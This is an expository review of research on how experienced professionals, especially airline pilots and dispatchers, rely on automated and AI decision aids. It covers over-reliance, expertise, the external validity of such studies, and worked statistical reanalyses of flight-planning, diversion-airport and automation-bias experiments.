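# Experienced professionals as participants in studies of AI advice, and how far the results generalise

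## What these studies measure and what it means for a result to generalise

A decision aid is an automated or AI system that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a prediction but leaves the decision to that person. Airline crews use such aids to plan routes, radiologists to find tumours, and judges to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Researchers in psychology, medicine, law and computer science run experiments to learn whether people decide better with an aid, and when they accept its mistakes. Some experiments test professionals, but many more test students or online participants, who cost less and are easier to find. It is often unclear how far the results from either group generalise to other people or to ordinary work outside an experiment.

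### A typical study

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, give a simple example. A participant sees details of a flight, such as its origin, carrier and recent delays, along with a model's prediction of whether it will be late, and then chooses whether to book. The researcher knows which flights were late, so they can measure how the prediction affects the quality of decisions by comparing participants who saw it with participants who did not. In many studies, participants answer alone first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. The researcher can then also count how often people switch to the advised answer and check whether they switch when they should.

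Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the aid. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers on human-AI decision making from 2019 to 2022. They describe the goal of much of this work as "appropriate reliance", in which the person recognises when to rely on the AI and when to work alone. They note that few experiments have achieved it. Studies also define the term differently, so two papers can both report a change in appropriate reliance but have measured different things. Hullman and colleagues found that some researchers use it for agreeing with a correct AI and disagreeing with an incorrect one, others for rating trust higher when the model is correct, and others for betting on whichever of the human and the AI predicts better.

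Judging whether a participant has decided badly is harder. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely has made a good decision, even if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues therefore propose that researchers can call behaviour biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from what the study provided. To do that, the participant would need to know the possible states of the world, how the information on the screen relates to them, which actions are available and how the researcher will score each one. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

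This gap matters a lot when the participants are professionals. Participants who do not know how they are scored have to guess what to aim for, and professionals will probably base that guess on their job. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer and a student who wants the most correct answers could agree on the probability of disease and still choose differently. The researcher might then mistake a difference in goals for a difference in skill or in willingness to take advice.

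### Professionals, experts and the conditions for skill

A professional does the tested kind of work for a living, whatever their measured skill. An expert performs the task demonstrably better than most. A novice has no training or experience in the work. Researchers can identify professionals by licence or job title, but they have to measure performance on the task to identify experts.

Even then, the answer depends on the standard of comparison. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) brings together two opposing research traditions. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied the successes of firefighters and other practitioners. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their peers' judgment. A fire captain, for example, counts as an expert if colleagues agree that fires spread less under that captain's command. Researchers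 in Kahneman's tradition compare people with a statistical formula that uses the same information. Experienced clinicians can beat novices and still do worse than the formula, so they would count as experts by Klein's standard but not by Kahneman's.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that experience produces skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Long-range political forecasting lacks the necessary regularity, and in research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper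 readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and infected them himself.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that decision researchers paid too little attention to the task. They had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in stable domains such as physics and found competence. In Shanteau's review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants showed skill, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Physicians, nurses and auditors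 appeared in both groups. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

So a study of "doctors" or "judges" is not necessarily a study of experts, and an aid may well be more accurate than the professionals who use it. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical prediction, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Their explanation is that when cues are weak, a formula is better than people at finding them and applies them more consistently.

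### Why skill alone can change the result

A simple model shows how much the results depend on the participant's own accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", the person working alone is right with probability h, and the aid is right with probability r. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to fail on the cases that the person finds hard. With only two answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only the aid is right in a share (1 − h)r of all cases, and only the person is right in a share h(1 − r).

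Now let the person switch to the aid's answer in a fraction s of disagreements, with no sense of which ones deserve it. Switching corrects some errors and introduces others, and the change in accuracy is

s(1 − h)r − sh(1 − r) = s(r − h).

Following the aid helps people who are less accurate than it is and hurts those who are more accurate, while s determines only the size of the effect. In an invented but plausible example, the aid is right 80% of the time (r = 0.8) and everyone switches to its answer in half of all disagreements (s = 0.5). A novice who is right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points in accuracy, while an expert who is right 90% of the time loses 5, even though both treat the advice the same way. A researcher would therefore recommend the aid after testing only novices, but warn against it after testing only experts.

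People are seldom that indiscriminate. They may notice that some advice looks wrong, or that their own first answer was shaky. Let s1 be the chance of switching when the aid is right and s0 the chance of switching when it is wrong. The change in accuracy becomes

(1 − h)r·s1 − h(1 − r)s0.

With s1 = 0.8 and s0 = 0.2, the same expert now gains 2.8 points. The table gives the arithmetic for 100 cases.

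| | Novice, right in 60 cases alone | Expert, right in 90 cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, aid right | 32 cases | 8 cases |
| Person right, aid wrong | 12 cases | 18 cases |
| Switching in half of all disagreements | 16 corrected, 6 spoiled: +10 | 4 corrected, 9 spoiled: −5 |
| Switching in 80% when the aid is right, 20% when it is wrong | 25.6 corrected, 2.4 spoiled: +23.2 | 6.4 corrected, 3.6 spoiled: +2.8 |

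By switching to the aid's answer, the expert can correct at most 8 cases in 100 but could get 18 wrong that they would otherwise have got right. To break even, the expert must be at least 2.25 times as likely to switch when the aid is right as when it is wrong (18 divided by 8). The novice gains overall even without being able to tell good advice from bad.

When an aid shares more of the expert's errors, the expert gains less from it. Suppose both accuracies stay the same, but the aid also fails on half of the 8 cases in which it could have corrected the expert. That leaves 4 cases in which the aid could correct the expert and 14 in which it could mislead them, and the gain shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.4. The simpler result, s(r − h), does not change, because overlapping errors remove equal numbers of helpful and harmful disagreements.

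Experiments are needed to establish whether professionals tell good advice from bad better than novices do. Kahneman and Klein give reasons to expect either answer. People in occupations with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seem to know where their competence ends. But confidence is generally a poor guide to accuracy, and professionals may feel no less sure when they stray outside the part of the job they have mastered. A useful study therefore reports how accurate participants were without the aid and counts switches towards right and wrong advice separately, because average accuracy with the aid combines all of these.

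### What a result has to carry across

External validity is the usual name for the generalisability of a result. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimental social scientists, borrows a standard definition of it as whether a causal relationship still holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes vary. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, turn these four dimensions into explicit statistical assumptions. They also insist that external validity is always relative to a stated target, because no experiment is valid everywhere. For a decision aid, the treatment is the aid, and the researcher has to name the people (the target population) and working conditions (the target setting) to which the conclusion should apply. The task is worth considering separately, because researchers often replace the real work with a simplified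 version, called a proxy task.

Differences between people do not stop a result from generalising if the aid affects everyone equally. Egami and Hartman cite survey experiments in which convenience samples gave much the same estimates as nationally representative ones, apparently because the effects varied little from person to person. Where effects do vary, a researcher can still adjust the estimate if the study measured the variables that influence both the size of the effect and who takes part. In the model above, accuracy without the aid is one such variable. But a researcher cannot reweight a sample of students to resemble airline captains if no student performs like a captain. Egami and Hartman's test is whether a characteristic varies at all within the experiment. If it does not, the researcher is extrapolating to conditions without data and needs an argument about mechanisms to justify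 it.

Salimzadeh and colleagues grade a task's complexity by the number of pieces of information a person must use, the number of steps, and whether either changes during the task. Most tasks in the 127 papers they reviewed involved a low or medium amount of information. The most complex tasks tended to resemble real problems, with higher risks and a need for specialist knowledge. They suggest that complexity may increase reliance on the AI because an overloaded person needs more help, and that this may become over-reliance because the same person is less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers had often chosen tasks for convenience, such as one with plentiful datasets and another that earlier studies had used.

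The aid in the experiment may also differ from the one at work. In Egami and Hartman's example, a political canvassing programme that succeeds with well-chosen canvassers may do less well when an organisation expands it and cannot recruit equally good ones. Software has a similar problem because developers keep changing it. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls generalising to a later time "temporal validity" and argues that findings lose their value quickly when the object of study changes quickly. He was writing about the internet and politics, but the argument fits AI tools at least as well, since a measured switching rate depends on how accurate the aid was and how it presented its advice.

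Settings affect results through features such as time pressure, workload and accountability. Egami and Hartman show that a researcher who has measured every feature of the setting that alters the effect can generalise the result to another setting where the values of those features are known. Randomising within a single setting cannot guarantee that the researcher has measured them all. A laboratory study in which participants do not risk being sued and every session ends after an hour holds many such features constant, so it cannot be used to estimate their influence.

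Finally, a study may measure one outcome in place of another that the researcher cannot observe. Egami and Hartman describe an experiment in Zimbabwe on fear and political dissent, in which the researcher could not ethically or practically measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she used survey questions and a low-risk act, wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Similarly, studies of decision aids may score answers on test cases instead of measuring patients' health or flight safety. Research on automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of checking other information, counts omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the aid did not report, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it.

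Egami and Hartman distinguish generalising the direction of an effect from generalising its size, and direction requires much weaker assumptions. A hospital weighing the cost of an aid needs the size, but a psychologist testing whether advice sways judgement may need only the direction. In the table, when people switch indiscriminately, even the direction fails to carry over from novices to experts. When they switch selectively, both groups gain, so the direction carries over, but an estimate from novices overstates the experts' benefit about eightfold. To check direction, Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately including several kinds of participants, outcomes or settings in the study and testing whether the sign of the effect holds across them.

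### From the laboratory to the field

In *Field Experiments*, the economists Harrison and List (2004) use six features to describe how close an experiment comes to ordinary life: the participants, the information they bring, the goods involved, the task and its rules, the stakes and the environment. A conventional laboratory experiment gives students an abstract task. An artefactual field experiment keeps the abstract task but recruits people who are not students. In a framed field experiment, the task, goods or information also come from the participants' own world, though participants know they are being studied. In a natural field experiment, participants go about their usual activities without knowing they are being studied.

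The scheme separates studies of decision aids that could all be described as having "tested radiologists". An experiment in which radiologists judge abstract shapes on a screen is artefactual. A reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of medical images, often with and without an aid, is closer to a framed experiment. A natural field experiment would switch the aid on and off at random in a working clinic without the doctors' knowledge, which is rarely practical. "Field study" is a broader term for any study of decisions in real work with real consequences, whether or not the staff know about the study or the aid is assigned at random.

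In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a similar set of levels for evaluating explanations of a model's output. In application-grounded evaluation, the most realistic level, specialists perform the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the application but that lay participants can do. This is cheaper and allows larger samples, and they recommend it for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a model against a formal measure, such as how few variables it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features a simplified task must keep to stand in for the real one. Six years later, Salimzadeh and colleagues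 still found it difficult to say how findings transfer between the levels.

Testing more experienced people or using a more realistic setting usually changes several things at once, so disagreements about whom to test are hard to settle. One view is that only professionals can show how professionals behave, because their accuracy, knowledge and habits all shape what they do with advice. An experiment by List at a sports-card show, described in the trial-design guide *Types of experiments*, gives this view some support. List gave people a mug or a chocolate bar and offered them a trade. Inexperienced consumers behaved as predicted by prospect theory, which holds that giving something up weighs more than gaining it, while people with intense market experience behaved as standard economics predicts. Others hold that novices are enough for studying general psychological mechanisms. Kahneman and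 Klein note that anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate, appears in courtrooms and property deals as well as in the laboratory, and the first study in Kahneman's own tradition found faulty statistical intuitions among professional methodologists. A third view is that the setting matters more than who is tested. List argued in 2007 that, for a large class of laboratory games, a representative environment does more for generalisability than a representative sample of people. He still defends laboratory work, and his *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026) rejects the idea that enthusiasm for field experiments amounts to a verdict against it. To tell these views apart, researchers need to give professionals and novices the same task and the same aid, and then follow the same kind of professional from the test session into real work.

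## Airline pilots and dispatchers using a flight-planning aid

Airline crews seldom fly exactly the route they planned. Storms drift, airports close and passengers fall ill, so pilots often have to find a new route in the air. They work with air traffic controllers and with dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. The new route must be safe, but it should also save fuel and time and avoid the worst turbulence, and the weather forecast may be wrong. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and their colleagues built a computer aid for this work, with support from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a test of the aid with 30 airline pilots.

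Layton and colleagues were concerned about "brittleness", the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual protection is to leave the final decision to a trained person, who should notice when the software has gone wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether a suggestion on the screen changes how that person explores and judges the alternatives. If it does, the person may be a weaker safeguard than the designers assume.

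### One aid in three versions

The aid ran on a Macintosh with two monitors. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared arrival time and remaining fuel for up to four routes. All 30 pilots had these displays, but they got their routes in different ways:

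- Ten pilots had to sketch every route themselves by clicking on navigational points. The computer then worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- Ten could sketch, but could also ask for a route. They set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer looked for the shortest route within those limits.
- Ten had both of these tools and also found a route waiting for them at the start of each case. The computer had chosen it to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

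The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Their commercial experience ranged from 1,200 to 28,000 hours, according to Smith, McCoy and colleagues' longer technical report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. The researchers assigned the pilots to the versions at random and spent about half of each three-hour session on training. Each pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. This was close to a framed field experiment in Harrison and List's scheme, although the pilots sat at a desk and no passengers depended on their choice.

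The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group, who made the choice named on the left.

| Choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: the slower route, south of the storm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: the computer's route north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

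### Where the computer's routes helped

In Case 2, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The storm looked smaller at its southern end, which made a southern detour tempting, but the aircraft would have met headwinds there and had tailwinds to the north. The southern routes took about 8 minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch routes by hand went south, and three of them had never opened the wind display. Only one of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's routes went south, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.044). Layton and colleagues had predicted this result because a pilot sketching by hand must search a very large number of routes.

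Case 1 is harder to score. All 30 pilots decided to pass north of a storm on a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and 18 of the 20 who could see a computer-generated route took it. Six of the ten who sketched stayed further from the storm. These six had considered that the storm might move further north than forecast, and most of the others had not. Layton and colleagues considered both routes reasonable, so counting only agreement with the computer would have shown a large effect of the aid, but not whether it made anyone's decision worse.

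In Case 4, pilots chose between routes north and south of a lone storm near Dallas. The storm was drifting towards the northern route. The southern route was more cautious, but took 3 minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. A third of the pilots thought the extra margin was worth the added time and fuel, and the version of the aid made little difference. Experienced people can disagree about such a trade-off without either side making an error, which is why the researchers wanted pilots to still be able to build their own routes.

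### Case 3 and the poor eastern route

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the computer would give bad advice. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with scattered thunderstorms along the route. Some had tops at 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The weather came from real records. A pilot could detour west and accept some turbulence, or go east, between two large, severe storms.

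The computer treated the forecast as certain when it searched for routes. On the forecast map, the eastern route passed between the two storm cells without touching rain or turbulence, so it met the strictest limits and the computer proposed it. But summer storms in Texas are changeable, and the cells could have grown and merged while the aircraft was between them. Any airline pilot could be expected to know this, and the researchers wanted to see whether pilots would still apply that knowledge after seeing the computer's route.

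One of the ten pilots who sketched chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically. Smith and colleagues conclude that the automatic design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one.

The evidence that the version of the aid made a difference is weak by Fisher's exact test. Suppose the same five of these 20 pilots would have flown east whichever version they used, so that chance alone decided how many of them were in each group. Of the 15,504 ways to pick five pilots out of 20, 4,704 give a split at least as uneven as one and four, in either direction, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.30. Combining the two groups that could get routes from the computer, which makes the comparison 1 in 10 against 7 in 20, lowers the p-value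 only to about 0.21.

A p-value of 0.30 does not show that the automatic route was harmless either. The observed difference is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 8 points fewer poor choices to 60 points more. With one poor choice in the sketching group, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least seven of the other ten pilots had flown east. A study would need about 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 40%. Ten per group is enough only when the effect is very large, as in Case 1, where the same test on 2 of 10 against 9 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.005.

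The 40% may also not hold in airline flying, because Case 3 was designed to make the software give bad advice, and four designed cases cannot show how often similar weather would do so in service. With the automatic version, the pilots made four fewer poor choices than with sketching in Case 2, but three more in Case 3. The poor choice in Case 2 wastes 8 minutes and some fuel, while the one in Case 3 takes an aircraft between two severe storms. An airline would have to weigh how often each occurs and how serious it is before deciding which version to install.

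### What the pilots were thinking

The four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route over-relied on the aid by the usual definition. Layton and colleagues did not dispute that these pilots had accepted a bad plan, but they objected to over-reliance as an explanation. They called such terms "rather shallow labels" because a designer cannot tell from them what to change.

The think-aloud records support their objection. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic route worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could ask for a route. So the group that made the most poor choices had also explored the most. Several of them looked at the eastern route, generated a western one, saw moderate turbulence on the last part of it and rejected it for that reason alone. That left only the computer's first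 suggestion, and they did not go back and consider what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong. One pilot who reasoned this way said in the debriefing that he would actually prefer to go west.

This makes Case 3 an awkward example of automation bias. Most of these pilots checked quite a lot, but they held the western route to a stricter standard than the eastern one.

The pilot who sketched the eastern route made his mistake without any suggestion. He chose one leg at a time, each time avoiding the nearest bad weather, and never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. When the researchers asked him afterwards, he too preferred the western route. Another sketching pilot avoided the gap between the storms by going around them to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. The table lists him as having avoided the poor route, although his plan was not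 a good one either. Making people do all the work therefore does not guarantee good decisions, and Layton and colleagues rejected the simple rule that less automation keeps the pilot safely involved.

Their account of Case 1 is more specific. They say the version of the aid affected which view of the map a pilot was looking at when he decided. To finish a northern route, a pilot who was sketching had to choose the next leg at a point close to the storm. He zoomed in, saw how near the direct leg would pass to the bad weather, and began to wonder about the forecast. Pilots who already had a complete route usually looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the storm. The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty in general, but they had not foreseen this effect and admitted that they had overlooked the same uncertainty themselves.

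Layton and colleagues could not have arrived at this explanation by counting final routes alone. It led them to propose a design that others can test, in which the computer offers the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them and look at the relevant weather. They warned that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not separate the effect of zooming in from the other differences between versions of the aid.

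The pilots' performance had no apparent relation to the amount or type of their flying experience, or to their experience with computers. Their commercial experience ranged from 1,200 to 28,000 hours, so a very strong protective effect of long service would probably have been visible. A moderate effect could easily have been missed, because only eight pilots chose the eastern route and they were spread over three versions. Flying hours may also be a poor measure of skill at this task. A pilot who detours round a storm seldom learns how the other route would have turned out, so pilots do not get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. Even the least experienced participant was a working airline pilot, so the finding does not support the idea that a student would have made the same choices.

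### The same experiment with dispatchers

Dispatchers were the natural next group to test because they share the planning with the crew but do not fly the aircraft. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) report an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They asked when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened planning, and how the dispatchers' reasoning changed.

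Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then analysed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. They concluded that a suggestion made while a person is still working on the problem can affect how that person understands the situation and evaluates the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

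The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect comes from something peculiar to pilots, such as cockpit training or the habit of watching automated systems fly the aircraft. In Egami and Hartman's terms, the researchers changed the people and held the aid and the task fixed, which is a sensible way to check whether the direction of an effect carries over. The two groups' situations were fairly similar, though. Dispatchers also read weather charts and plan routes for a living, and they used the same software, which treated forecasts as certain. Both groups may go wrong in Case 3 for the same reason, and a different program or an easier storm could remove it.

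### Choosing a diversion airport

Three decades after the first experiment, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied a different aid for a related decision, which airport to divert to when a flight cannot reach its destination. Pilots currently gather the information for this from several tools. The researchers put it all on a tablet, with a map and a table showing the surrounding airports and their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

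The researchers compared four versions of the aid, each with eight pilots. In the plain version, pilots saw the table only after an emergency began, with no advice. In the recommendation version, the system also ranked the airports, picked out up to three and marked possible problems in yellow and red. Pilots with continuous support could see the table and the coloured marks during normal flight as well, so they could prepare for an emergency, but they never received a recommendation. The fourth group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations once an emergency began. Even the plain version included the full table, so the comparison measures the effect of adding advice to well-organised information. The rankings came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, and it used so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why an airport ranked first.

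The 32 pilots flew for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. All but two were first officers, so the study provides little evidence about captains, who have final responsibility for a flight. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop flight simulator with realistic Airbus controls and worked through three emergencies while thinking aloud, always in the same order.

#### Four pilots and a wrong prediction

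Before the main study, Zhang and colleagues discussed their draft scenarios with four other professional pilots, which improved the scenarios. In one, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The nearest airport is Casablanca, but the four pilots said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. The researchers therefore had the system recommend Casablanca, expecting pilots in the main study to resist, but this prediction turned out to be wrong.

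In the main study, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who received no advice. Fourteen said they would generally have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the patient was in danger. Some who had flown in the region thought their colleagues' reluctance to divert to Africa was common but unjustified in this case. The four professionals' discussion of the decision was therefore a poor guide to what a larger group would do when they had to make it. A researcher who had treated the four pilots' answer as correct would have scored almost everyone as over-reliant.

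#### Hanover

The last scenario corresponded to Layton and colleagues' Case 3. Hamburg airport closes because of a power failure about an hour before landing. The system recommends Hanover, the usual alternative, but does not account for the other aircraft that will also head there. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The four pilots in the focus group had raised this problem unprompted.

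Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic. The researchers told pilots who mentioned the traffic that the airport was running out of room. The p-values in the table come from the paper, which used one-sided Fisher tests against the plain version.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | |
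| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 0.28 |

The rise from one pilot to six is the best evidence in either experiment that bad advice changed professionals' decisions, but it is only moderately strong. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and neither version of the result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the error, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.

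Zhang and colleagues also argue that continuous support lets pilots use recommendations with less over-reliance. Their counts differ in that direction but do not establish the claim. Comparing 6 of 8 with recommendations alone to 3 of 8 with both recommendations and continuous support gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.31, and comparing 6 of 8 to the 4 of 8 with continuous support alone gives about 0.61. Only one of the three advised groups differed significantly from the group using the plain version, which is not evidence that the three differed from one another.

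It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the recommendation itself. The system put a red mark on Berlin, a good alternative, because its runways were slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the red mark also judged the runways acceptable, but found the colour hard to ignore. The recommendation group saw both the marks and the ranking, so either could have pushed them towards Hanover.

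In their comments, five of the seven pilots with the plain table who avoided Hanover gave traffic as a reason, so knowledge of the problem was common in this population. Only two pilots in the recommendation group mentioned it, and both had first set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, which means working from the situation to a decision instead of starting from the system's answer and checking it. They caution that pilots may have used strategies they never mentioned. This also affects the measure of over-reliance, because a pilot who silently considered the traffic and dismissed it would look the same as one who forgot about it.

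In both experiments, most professionals without advice avoided the poor option, nine out of ten in Case 3 and seven out of eight at Hamburg, so an aid was more likely to worsen their decisions than improve them. The poor advice also came third each time, after two cases in which nearly everyone had gone along with the computer. Layton and colleagues gave all pilots the cases in the same order, and Zhang and colleagues put a reliable recommendation first to establish trust. That may resemble real service, where an aid is usually right, but the experiments don't show how pilots would have treated the same bad advice if they had seen it first.

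#### Time, and the pilots' own views

Advice saved time only in some emergencies. After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073, with a 95% interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster). Zhang and colleagues accept this as significant at a 10% threshold, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Their plausible explanation is that six of the eight pilots with both already had a plan and used the recommendation to confirm it, while pilots who saw only the recommendation had to start checking it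 from scratch. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and decision times did not differ between versions.

In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or saw no use in them. One pilot compared a recommendation to a captain announcing a favourite airport. The first officer will probably just agree, so a good captain lets the first officer speak first. Some participants likewise wanted the system to hold back its recommendation until the pilot had decided.

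That comparison also points to the largest gap between this experiment and ordinary flying, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Airliners have two pilots, trained to question each other, but the researchers tested pilots one at a time because pairs would have been too hard to recruit. The participants also lacked some of the maps and performance calculators they use at work, and had only a token version of the conversations with the airline and air traffic control that a real diversion involves. A second pilot or a controller might have mentioned the queue at Hanover. For these open-ended situations, Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing incident reports once such a system is in service, as the aviation industry already does to improve safety.

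## Automation bias in airline pilots and in students

The flight-planning experiments included only people from aviation, so they cannot show whether a student would have followed the same bad advice. In the 1990s, one research group studied both pilots and students. Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, tested airline pilots in a simulator, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested students on a much simpler task. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two of these experiments as concurrent efforts to answer the same question.

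Mosier and Skitka's group looked for both omission errors, made when the aid gives no warning, and commission errors, made when its instruction is wrong. The best route around a storm had been open to disagreement, but this group staged events in which the aid clearly contradicted the rest of the display, which made errors easier to identify.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

The group published its first full experiment with pilots in 1998. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the old dials and computers do much of the navigation and monitoring. Aviation Today, a trade publication, described the work in March 2000. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the simulation, the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers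 had reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indicators could help them recognise a fire.

Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' answers matter because, without them, someone could defend the shutdown. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, given the warning and the lack of other signs, F the harm of ignoring a real fire, and S the harm of shutting down a healthy engine. Shutting down is the better choice when pF > (1 − p)S, or p > S/(S + F). If ignoring a real fire were 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary shutdown (an invented ratio), a pilot should shut down the engine at any probability above 1 in 21, or just under 5%. An outside observer cannot call the shutdown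 a mistake without knowing these values, but can say that the pilots did not meet the standard set by their own answers.

The event had no control group of pilots who flew without the automated warning. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to having one. In that study, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Both groups were professionals, so the equipment is a more likely explanation for this gap than it would be for a gap between pilots and students.

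#### Remembering signs that were not there

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that pilots who shut down an engine justified the decision by "remembering" several indicators confirming a fire. None of those indicators had been present, so researchers who relied on the pilots' explanations would have been misled. Mosier calls these false memories phantom memory, and her group found it again in professional crews in a study published in 2001.

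Mosier thinks experience can contribute to the problem. A pilot who knows what an engine fire looks like on the panel expects to see the whole pattern, and may see it when only the warning is there. That is plausible, but the false memories could also have formed later, when the pilots had to explain themselves, in which case they would not have caused the shutdown. Pilots' recollections after a flight are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The flight-planning researchers avoided some of this difficulty by having pilots think aloud as they worked.

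Mosier argues more broadly that modern cockpits require analytical thinking. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and sense when to begin a descent, but has to compare numbers on a screen step by step, because the same digits can mean different things in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. In the account Mosier quotes, the pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode their setting of "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two settings look similar on the panel.

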